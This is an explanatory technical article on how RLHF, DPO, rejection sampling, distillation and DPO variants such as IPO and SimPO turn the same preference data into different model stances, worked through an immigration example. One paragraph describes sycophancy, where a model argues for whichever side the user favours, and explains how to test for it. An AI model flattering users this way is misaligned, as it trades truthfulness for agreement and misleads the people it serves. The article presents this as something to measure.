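# Why the same preference data yields different values depending on how it is used in training

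## Preference data and the main ways to train on it

Preference data consists of judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers of language models collect it late in training, once a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and can write fluently. They take a prompt, obtain two responses to it, and ask a person or another model to choose between them. The prompt, the two responses and the choice form a *preference pair*. Datasets range from a few thousand pairs to more than a million.

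Developers can train on the same preference dataset in several ways, and the choice affects how the finished model behaves. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models on identical preference pairs with different algorithms, and the models took different positions on topics such as immigration and abortion. The *procedure* is everything about training other than the dataset: the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), the source of the responses, any penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the settings. Because changing the procedure can change a model's positions even when the dataset stays the same, the data alone don't fully explain the model's values.

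### One pair and what its label leaves out

Bhatia and colleagues use the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" as their running example. One response might answer no and argue that immigrants fill jobs and that a country gains by admitting them. Another might answer yes and argue that wages and public services cannot bear more arrivals. If an annotator picks the pro-immigration response, the record is usually written as a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response (for "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected response (for "loser").

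The triple ranks two responses to one prompt, but the chosen response may still be bad. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that every response being compared may be wrong and that models can still learn from the comparison. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs in Meta's safety data, so the chosen one was only the less bad of the two. Training a model to imitate the chosen response in such a pair will teach it something quite different from training it only to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

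The preference pair also leaves out how strongly the annotator preferred the pro-immigration answer. Developers often collect this information. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes ratings on a seven-point scale for a later generation of models. But training often discards these ratings. Lambert gives the example of an eight-point scale that its users reduced to a binary signal. This loses information. Meta's safety reward model, a model trained to predict such choices, agreed with annotators on 94.3% of the "significantly better" pairs in Meta's own safety test set but on only 55.3% of the pairs in the weakest category, where guessing would get about 50%. The Llama 2 team therefore added a margin to its loss, larger for stronger preferences. Lambert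 reports in *Lecture 2* of a course built on the textbook that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains at scale.

The triple also doesn't record why the annotator preferred one answer. The annotator may favour immigration, or may have found the other answer rude, badly argued or too short. Bhatia and colleagues examined two popular preference datasets and found that the answers in most pairs differ in wording, tone or length but take nearly the same position. The annotator's instructions are missing too. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, told their annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could correctly give a pair opposite labels under those two instructions.

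Preference labels also depend on who judges. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a different contractor would have produced a different label on more than a quarter of comparisons. The team wrote that its method aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly its labellers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. In many datasets the judge is not a person. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists language models and the votes on public web comments among the sources of preference labels.

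### The shared machinery

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response. It does so one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In this view, the model is a *policy*, a rule for choosing outputs. It is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters. Every training procedure changes $\theta$ to move probability from some responses to others.

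*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is the simplest way of moving it. Developers supply example responses, and training raises their probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The loss is the average negative log-probability of the examples, so it falls as the model becomes more likely to write them. The formula does not include worse responses. Preference training normally starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, and developers keep a frozen copy of that model as the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

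To get from verdicts to numbers, most methods assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function, $\sigma$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these chances. Lambert calls the assumption a useful approximation. One of its limits is that, on a question like immigration, a 73% chance can describe either a single hesitant judge or a hundred confident judges who split 73 to 27.

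The remaining ingredient is a measure of drift. The *KL divergence* between the policy and the reference model is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

that is, the average, over responses the policy itself produces, of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference model did. It equals zero when the two agree and grows as they part. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) combines this measure with the scores in one objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as

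$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Training maximizes the policy's average score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model's scores are reliable only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

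A toy case shows how strongly $\beta$ affects the result. Suppose that only the two immigration answers exist, that the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and that the pro-immigration answer scores 1 and the other 0. Shifting the policy to 90–10 raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.9 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.37. The penalty for this shift is 0.04 at $\beta = 0.1$, far less than the gain, but 0.74 at $\beta = 2$, more than the gain. The best policy gives the pro-immigration answer about 62% of the time at $\beta = 2$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. With the same verdict and scores, changing only $\beta$ determines whether the model leans slightly towards immigration or almost always argues for it.

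### Four routes for the same pair

The RLHF route has two stages. In the first, developers fit a *reward model*, usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced so that it outputs one number. What goes in is the set of preference pairs, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which pushes the score of the pro-immigration answer up relative to the score of the other. In the second stage neither answer appears. The policy receives a prompt and writes a new response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, often *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely, with the $\beta$ charge subtracted from the score. Ouyang and colleagues used prompts with no human labels at all for this stage, about 31,000 of them. The policy may well answer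 the immigration question with a careful survey of both sides, a kind of text no annotator compared with anything. It still gets a score, because the reward model extrapolates from the pairs it was fitted to. What comes out is a policy shaped by that extrapolation, and the original pair has reached it only in this indirect form.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) removes both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the RLHF objective above. The inputs are the pairs and the reference model, and the computation needs just four numbers per pair, the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model. Let $g_w$ be the chosen response's gain, its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and let $g_l$ be the rejected response's gain. The loss is then

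$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta g_w - \beta g_l)\big]$$

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen, pro-immigration answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected, anti-immigration answer −38. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. After some updates, the policy gives the two answers −39 and −43. The chosen answer has gained 1 and the rejected answer has lost 5, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket is 0.6 and the loss has dropped to 0.44. If both answers had become less likely, at −42 and −46, the bracket and the loss would have been the same. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it doesn't determine where the probability goes. DPO produces a policy directly, and for this prompt it trains on only these two texts.

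With *rejection sampling*, developers again fit a reward model to the pairs, but they use it to select responses for SFT. The current model produces several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers apply ordinary SFT to the best one. If the model writes ten answers about immigration and the one most favourable to immigration scores highest, that answer becomes the example to imitate. The other nine are discarded, which *RS-DPO* (2024) suggests is one reason for the method's weak results in that paper's comparison. The Llama 2 team identified two differences from PPO. Rejection sampling explores many responses per prompt, while PPO draws only one. It also draws them all from the model as it stood at the start of the round, while PPO samples afresh after each update. Repeated rounds narrow the second difference. A cruder version skips the reward model and runs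 SFT on the chosen responses in the dataset.

*Distillation* trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model that has already been trained by one of the other routes. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student learns to reproduce those answers through SFT or to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each next token. The student's training set contains the teacher's text on immigration, but no comparison and neither of the two answers the annotator read. Meta used distillation within the Llama 2 family. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, went through rejection sampling, and the smaller models learned from the answers selected from its output.

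| Route | Uses the rejected response? | Samples new responses? | Needs a second model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | Yes, but only to fit the reward model | Yes, from the policy as it learns | Yes: reward model and reference model |
| DPO | Yes, directly in the policy's loss | No | Yes: reference model, but no reward model |
| Rejection sampling | Only to fit the reward model | Yes, in rounds, from the model at the start of each round | Yes: reward model |
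| Distillation | Not in the student's training | Yes, normally from the teacher | Yes: teacher |

The sampling column reflects a distinction made throughout the field between *offline* training, which uses a fixed set of responses, and *on-policy* training, which uses responses that the model produces as it learns. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) organise their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, around a similar distinction, between text that came from the learner and text that came from elsewhere. They argue that outside text can show a model behaviour it would rarely produce by itself, while training on its own samples can correct what it actually does. Real pipelines mix the two. The Llama 3 developers, for instance, took the responses that rejection sampling had passed over and used them as rejected responses in new preference pairs.

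RLHF is the oldest of the preference-based training methods. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, then to summarisation, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used it to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. DPO appeared in May 2023. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from the same course, people didn't find data and settings that worked until that autumn, after which the method spread quickly through open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. Later variants include IPO and conservative DPO, which alter the loss; SimPO, which removes the reference model; and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad.

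### What counts as a model's values

"Values", for the purpose of comparing procedures, are things that someone can measure: the positions a model takes and the behaviour it shows. The most direct measurement concerns *stance*, meaning whether a response supports, opposes or stays neutral on the matter at issue. Bhatia and colleagues assembled 550 open questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, and had each model answer every question five times. GPT-4o then classified each answer, and the researchers converted its probabilities for the three labels into a distribution. A model's value on a topic $T$ is the average of those distributions:

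$$v_T(s) = \frac{1}{250} \sum_{i=1}^{50} \sum_{j=1}^{5} p_{ij}(s)$$

Here $p_{ij}(s)$ is the probability that the model's $j$-th answer to the $i$-th question on the topic takes stance $s$, which can be support, neutral or oppose. If a model's probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.20 before preference training to 0.50 after it, the stance has drifted by 0.30. The classification looks sound. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92%, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label in 93% of 25,000 cases.

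The neutral category includes both balanced answers and answers that avoid the question. Of 500 neutral conversations the team examined from one SFT dataset, 62% were refusal-style responses and 38% were balanced discussions. Refusal is worth measuring separately, because a model that declines to discuss immigration can otherwise receive the same score as one that sets out the case on each side, even though users would notice the difference immediately.

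Lambert describes *sycophancy* as over-agreeing with the user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, even when this makes the answer less truthful. One can test for it by asking the same question with different user opinions attached. A sycophantic model might argue for immigration to a user who favours it and against it to a user who does not, so its average stance across both answers would be near the middle. Other behaviours need their own tests. Ivison and colleagues scored their models on truthfulness and safety, among other things, and a training procedure may well change one of these without changing the model's stances on immigration.

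None of these measurements establishes that a model is committed to a position. Bhatia and colleagues treat stances as evidence of underlying positions, much as economists infer preferences from purchases. This inference has some support when a stance stays the same across many differently worded questions, but their own materials show how badly it can mislead. To build preference pairs with opposed stances, they had a single model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, with instructions on which value to hold. A stance classifier would classify both sets as showing firm conviction. Ouyang and colleagues had the same problem measuring honesty. They had no way to infer their model's beliefs and compare them with what it wrote, so they measured whether its statements were true. A stance score can similarly be used to predict how a model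 will answer similar questions in similar conditions. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the position would survive an argumentative user, a contrary instruction, or a task in which the model has to act on it.

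## When the methods should produce the same model

In theory, RLHF and DPO should produce the same model. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO as a more direct way to reach the policy that RLHF's two stages would have produced. The derivation depends on several conditions that rarely all hold in practice. If the two methods produce models with different stances from the same pairs, at least one condition has failed.

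### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Take a single prompt $x$. In the RLHF objective, the score and the drift penalty are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Now build a new distribution by multiplying the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential of its score:

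$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With this definition the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. At its optimum, RLHF therefore reweights the reference model's probabilities according to reward. If one response's reward is higher than another's by $\beta$, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e$ (about 2.7) times what it was under the reference model.

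Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because there are far too many possible texts. But one can turn the formula round and solve it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Both scores contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is the difference between the two responses' gains over the reference model, the $g_w$ and $g_l$ of the DPO loss, here measured with $\pi^*$ as the policy:

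$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta g_w^* - \beta g_l^*\big)$$

This gives the probability of a human choice in terms of two policies, with no separate reward model. The DPO loss is the negative log of that probability for the recorded choices, with the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$. DPO therefore fits a reward model too. Its score for a response, called the *implicit reward*, is $\beta$ times the gain, which is a log-ratio of two probabilities.

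Rafailov and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, restricting scores to this form does not limit which human choices they can predict or which best policies they can lead to. Two sets of scores that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy, and shifting any set by such constants can produce exactly one set that is a log-ratio between a policy and the reference model.

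### The equivalence theorems

The derivation lets the policy be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines when the equivalence still holds under this restriction. Every policy defines a scoring function, the sum of its log-probabilities over the tokens of a response. The paper's first theorem assumes that the reward models a developer can train are exactly the scoring functions defined by the available policies. It also assumes exact optimisation, sets $\beta$ to 1, and replaces the penalty for drift with a bonus for varied output, so there is no reference model. Under these conditions, fitting a policy directly to the pairs gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning.

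Fitting the reward model and fitting the policy directly are the same optimization over the same functions, so they produce the same function. Reinforcement learning then searches for the available policy closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution implied by that function. Because that distribution is itself an available policy, reinforcement learning produces the same policy as direct fitting.

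A second theorem adds the reference model back and reaches the same conclusion for DPO and RLHF. It also requires that the network can represent the policies that would be best without any restriction.

For simplicity, both proofs assume a single best solution. Swamy and colleagues note that when there are several, the argument applies to the whole set, so RLHF and DPO have the same set of optimal policies regardless of the dataset's size or which responses it covers. The theorems don't establish which of these policies a given training run will reach.

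Swamy and colleagues argue that RLHF cannot learn more from a dataset by having the reward model score thousands of responses that no annotator saw. They cite the data processing inequality, the result in information theory that processing a signal never increases the information it carries about its source. Suppose a reward model trained on the immigration pairs scores 10,000 fresh answers. The scores depend on the annotators only through the reward model, which depends on the annotators only through the pairs. Fitting the reward model can lose some of the information the annotators conveyed, and scoring new text cannot add to it. New human information would enter only if people judged the fresh answers, or if the developer used a reward model trained on other people's choices.

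Redundant samples might still make a solution easier to find. Swamy and colleagues compare them to extra numbers in a Sudoku grid, which help the solver even when the existing numbers already determine the answer. They were sceptical of this explanation, although they found an advantage for training on fresh samples in their own experiments.

### One comparison, three answers

A small example shows how much the data can leave undetermined. Suppose a model can answer the immigration question in only three ways. Answer A argues for immigration, B argues against it, and C surveys both sides. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Annotators compared A with B many times and chose A 75% of the time, but they never compared C with either. Let $\beta = 1$.

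A 75% win rate means that A's score exceeds B's by $\log 3$, or about 1.10. RLHF also needs a score for C, but the pairs do not provide one. If the reward model gives C the same score as B, the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies A's reference probability by 3 and leaves the others unchanged, which gives 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by their sum, 2, gives 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10.

DPO constrains only the ratio of A's probability to B's. That ratio is 5 to 3 in the reference model, and annotators prefer A by 3 to 1, so the loss reaches its minimum whenever A is five times as likely as B. The RLHF policy meets that condition, but so does a policy that assigns 0.05 to A, 0.01 to B and 0.94 to the third response.

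| Policy | A (for) | B (against) | C (both sides) | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 |
| C scores the same as B | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| C scores the same as A | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| C scores 4.95 above B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 1.31 |

A stance classifier would find that the model in the second row usually supports immigration and that the model in the last row is almost always neutral. Both models fit the annotators' choices equally well. The data does not determine the probability of C, so it depends on the training procedure. In RLHF, it depends on how the reward model extrapolates to C. In DPO, it depends on how updates aimed at A and B happen to change it.

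Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, so does any policy that rescales its probabilities on the responses in the data by a common factor and spreads the remaining probability over all other responses in any way. They also show that, in an idealised model, a gradient step does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. If C stayed at 0.2 throughout, A and B would share the other 0.8 five to one, giving yet another policy, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.13 and 0.20. But when they trained a language model on a single pair, the probability of an unseen response similar in meaning to the chosen one rose noticeably. A response that surveyed both sides but leaned towards immigration might therefore gain probability along with A.

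RLHF's KL penalty guards against this because it applies to every response the policy produces, including C, while the DPO loss depends only on A and B. If the reward model gives C the same reward as B, the second-row policy scores 0.69 on the RLHF objective and the last-row policy scores −1.25, so reinforcement learning would move away from the last-row policy. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* using small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

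Xu and colleagues also claim to prove that DPO can reach every policy that RLHF can, and some that RLHF cannot. Their proof relies on a third response that the reference model gives a probability of exactly zero, which RLHF can never raise. The proof does not apply to the immigration case, where C starts at 0.2. A reward model that scored C 4.95 above B would fit the pairs perfectly, and RLHF would then produce the last row of the table.

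### The assumptions behind the equivalence

Coverage is one of five conditions. For the two methods to arrive at the same policy, and for that policy to be the one the theory describes:

- the annotators must share one reward function;
- the reward model and the policy must be able to express the same functions;
- the pairs must cover enough of the possible responses;
- training must find the exact optimum;
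- both methods must use the same reference model and the same $\beta$.

A failure of the shared-reward assumption alone does not make the methods produce different models, because both fit the same Bradley–Terry likelihood. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the failure does change what their common solution represents.

RLHF and DPO can produce different models when the reward model and the policy have mismatched function classes. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods assuming unlimited data, judging each policy by the RLHF objective computed with the true scores. If the reward model can express the true scores but the policy class does not include the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. RLHF searches the available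 policies for the one with the highest objective value, whereas DPO searches for the one whose log-ratios best predict the annotators' choices, which may be a worse policy. If the policy class includes the best policy but the reward model cannot express the true scores, DPO has the advantage, because RLHF passes the reward model's errors on to the policy. When both are too limited, the methods perform equally well if their function classes match, and otherwise either can do better.

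Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, and treated a separate reward model's scores as the true ones. They compared RLHF with an online form of DPO, which trains on pairs drawn from the current policy. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model. These experiments are small, but such mismatches between policy and reward model are common. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

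The methods can still produce different models when the reward model and the policy have the same architecture. A reward model gives one score to a finished response. A policy chooses the first word before the rest exists, so its probabilities must already reflect how well each possible continuation is likely to score. The same preference for balanced answers can therefore be a simple function for a reward model and a complicated one for a policy.

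Poor coverage leaves the policy undetermined, as it did for answer C. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that if the best responses are missing from the pairs, lowering the DPO loss does not directly raise their probability, however far the loss falls. The coverage needed depends on the method. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which credits the result to Song and colleagues, offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. Roughly, global coverage means that the data covers anything a policy might produce, and partial coverage means that it covers what policies near the reference model produce. The online guarantee still requires the reward model to be accurate on the responses of those nearby policies.

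Even global coverage is not enough if the policy class is too small. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and unlimited comparisons among them. DPO moves the policy in the desired direction, in the opposite direction, or perhaps not at all, depending on how often each pair appears. A policy that cannot fit every comparison fits the frequent ones best, so two datasets with identical win rates can produce opposite results if one repeats a certain pair more often.

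One reason exact optimisation fails is that most datasets record a single verdict per pair, which looks like a 100% win rate. The loss then keeps falling as the reward gap between the two responses grows, so a sufficiently flexible model has no optimum to reach, and the result depends on when training stops. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes DPO and several related methods as one objective that pulls the implicit reward gap towards a target, which is infinite for ordinary DPO. A reward model trained on single verdicts has the same problem, but nothing ensures that it and the DPO policy stop at equivalent points.

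The other difficulty is limited data. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the true score depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, that is $69/n$ against $1{,}000/n$. DPO can't benefit from the small number of relevant features as reward learning does, because its policy has to account for later words, which mixes the irrelevant features back in. They also found that reward models learned the preferences from fewer examples than DPO did on a real safety dataset cut down to between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs.

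The last condition concerns the reference model and $\beta$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the relation between them as

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The annotators supply only the score difference in the last term. Suppose the reference model had given A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.7. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy would still produce B more often than A, by 7 to 3, although annotators chose A three times out of four. At $\beta = 0.5$, it would produce A more often, by 9 to 7. Doubling every reward model score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so developers can also change the result by rescaling the scores.

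Yang and colleagues seem to go too far when they conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best RLHF policy prefers the chosen response in every pair. The derivation never uses that condition, and with a 75% win rate the DPO loss reaches its minimum at the same 7-to-3 preference for B. Their formula does show that the loss can fall while the model still favours the rejected answer, but RLHF's optimum can favour the rejected answer too.

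Training can also move a good reference model away from the annotators' preferences. If the model already favoured A over B by 3 to 1, exactly matching the annotators, training at $\beta = 1$ would push the ratio to 9 to 1. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Explicit Preference Optimization* for DPO and a broad family of similar losses. Under mild assumptions, a policy that improves on prompts where the reference model was poor must get worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal.

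In practice the two methods often don't share a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that wrote the responses, but for one public dialogue dataset that model was unknown, so they used another model fine-tuned on the chosen responses. The preference data had therefore shaped the reference model before DPO began. Xu and colleagues got their best PPO results by slowly updating the reference model toward the policy during training, so the penalty no longer measured drift from the starting point.

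## How DPO and its variants treat the same pair

IPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO can train on the same dataset as DPO, but each changes the model differently in response to the same pair. IPO stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses once it reaches a set size, while DPO keeps widening it for as long as training continues.

### The DPO gradient

Gradient descent changes a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the DPO loss as

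$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\beta g_l - \beta g_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The term in square brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy matches the reference model and both gains are zero. Once the policy has shifted towards the pro-immigration answer enough that $\beta g_w - \beta g_l = 3$, the weight is down to 0.05. If the difference is $-3$ instead, because the policy has shifted towards the rejected answer, the weight is 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could make the model degenerate.

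DPO weights a preference pair by how far the model's preference between the two answers has shifted from the reference model's, so the pair starts with the same weight whichever answer the model already favoured. The weight never reaches zero, so the updates shrink but don't stop.

The DPO loss gives the two log-probabilities equal weight, but it is more sensitive to the probability of the less likely response. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) differentiates the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability and gets $\beta\,\sigma(\beta g_l - \beta g_w)/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. The expression for the chosen response has the opposite sign and $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ in the denominator. If the rejected response is a tenth as likely as the chosen one, taking a small amount of probability from it lowers the loss ten times as much as giving that amount to the chosen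 response. Cho and colleagues conclude that the rejected responses come to dominate training.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that varying the quality of the rejected responses barely changed performance when the chosen ones were held fixed. Improving the chosen responses while holding the rejected ones fixed consistently improved performance. Despite the apparent conflict, rejected responses can still supply most of the gradient even if it matters little which poor responses the dataset contains.

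### IPO and unanimous labels

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace a weakness of DPO to the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators choose A over B with probability $p$, the model implies that their scores differ by the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raising $p$ from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to the difference, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. At 100% the difference is infinite. The best policy then gives B a probability of zero, however large $\beta$ is, because no finite penalty for drifting from the reference model can offset an infinite reward.

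*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) uses the win probability instead of the log-odds. The reward for a response is the chance that annotators prefer it to another response drawn from the distribution that supplied the comparisons, so it lies between 0 and 1. The coefficient $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$, and the best policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{\text{reward}/\tau}$, then rescaled so they sum to 1.

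Suppose that A and B are the only responses, that each is equally likely to be drawn, and that annotators always choose A. Half of A's opponents are B, which it always beats, and half are copies of itself, which it beats half the time, so its reward is 0.75. B's reward is 0.25. The difference is 1/2, and dividing by $\tau$ gives the target in the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(g_w - g_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

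The gradient has the same direction as DPO's, but its weight is proportional to the distance from the target. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target gap is 5, so training widens a smaller gap and narrows a larger one.

When annotators disagree, some records name A as the winner and others name B, and each loss settles on a compromise. For two responses, with $\beta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1, the best gap between A's gain and B's gain is:

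| Share of annotators choosing A | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the unanimous case on a toy problem with three responses and one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO put all the probability on the top response at every value of $\tau$ they tried. IPO stayed near the reference policy when $\tau$ was large. They presented the experiments as illustrations and did not train a language model.

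The unanimous case matters because most datasets have one label per pair. Even with three annotators, a response that 80% of people prefer will win all three votes about half the time. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, distinguish a preference that everyone shares from one that a single person reported. A DPO dataset normally records both the same way, although the infinite ratio is correct for the first and the second needs more labels.

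Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust than DPO in practice, even though both start from the same labels. Developers regularise RLHF's reward model, so it underfits and assigns finite scores even to one-sided pairs, which lets the KL penalty keep the policy near the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so its developers have to rely on measures such as early stopping.

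IPO keeps the reference model, but only to limit the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that neither IPO nor DPO keeps each response's own probability near its reference value. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that IPO's solution also depends on how developers chose the responses to compare. Suppose annotators always prefer A to B, and that A and B each beat a third response, C, equally often. If C makes up half the responses drawn, IPO's optimal gap between A and B is half what it would be without C, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

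Later papers write the IPO loss in several ways. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) puts the coefficient inside the square and sets the target to 1/2. This does not move the minimum, but it makes the gradient 100 times smaller when the coefficient is 0.1.

### SimPO and ORPO: training without a reference model

DPO rewards a response for gaining probability relative to the reference model, but the finished model generates text from its own probabilities alone. A response can therefore have the higher DPO reward and still be the less likely of the two. *SimPO* (2024) removes this mismatch by using the policy's average log-probability per token as the reward:

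$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)\big], \qquad a = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

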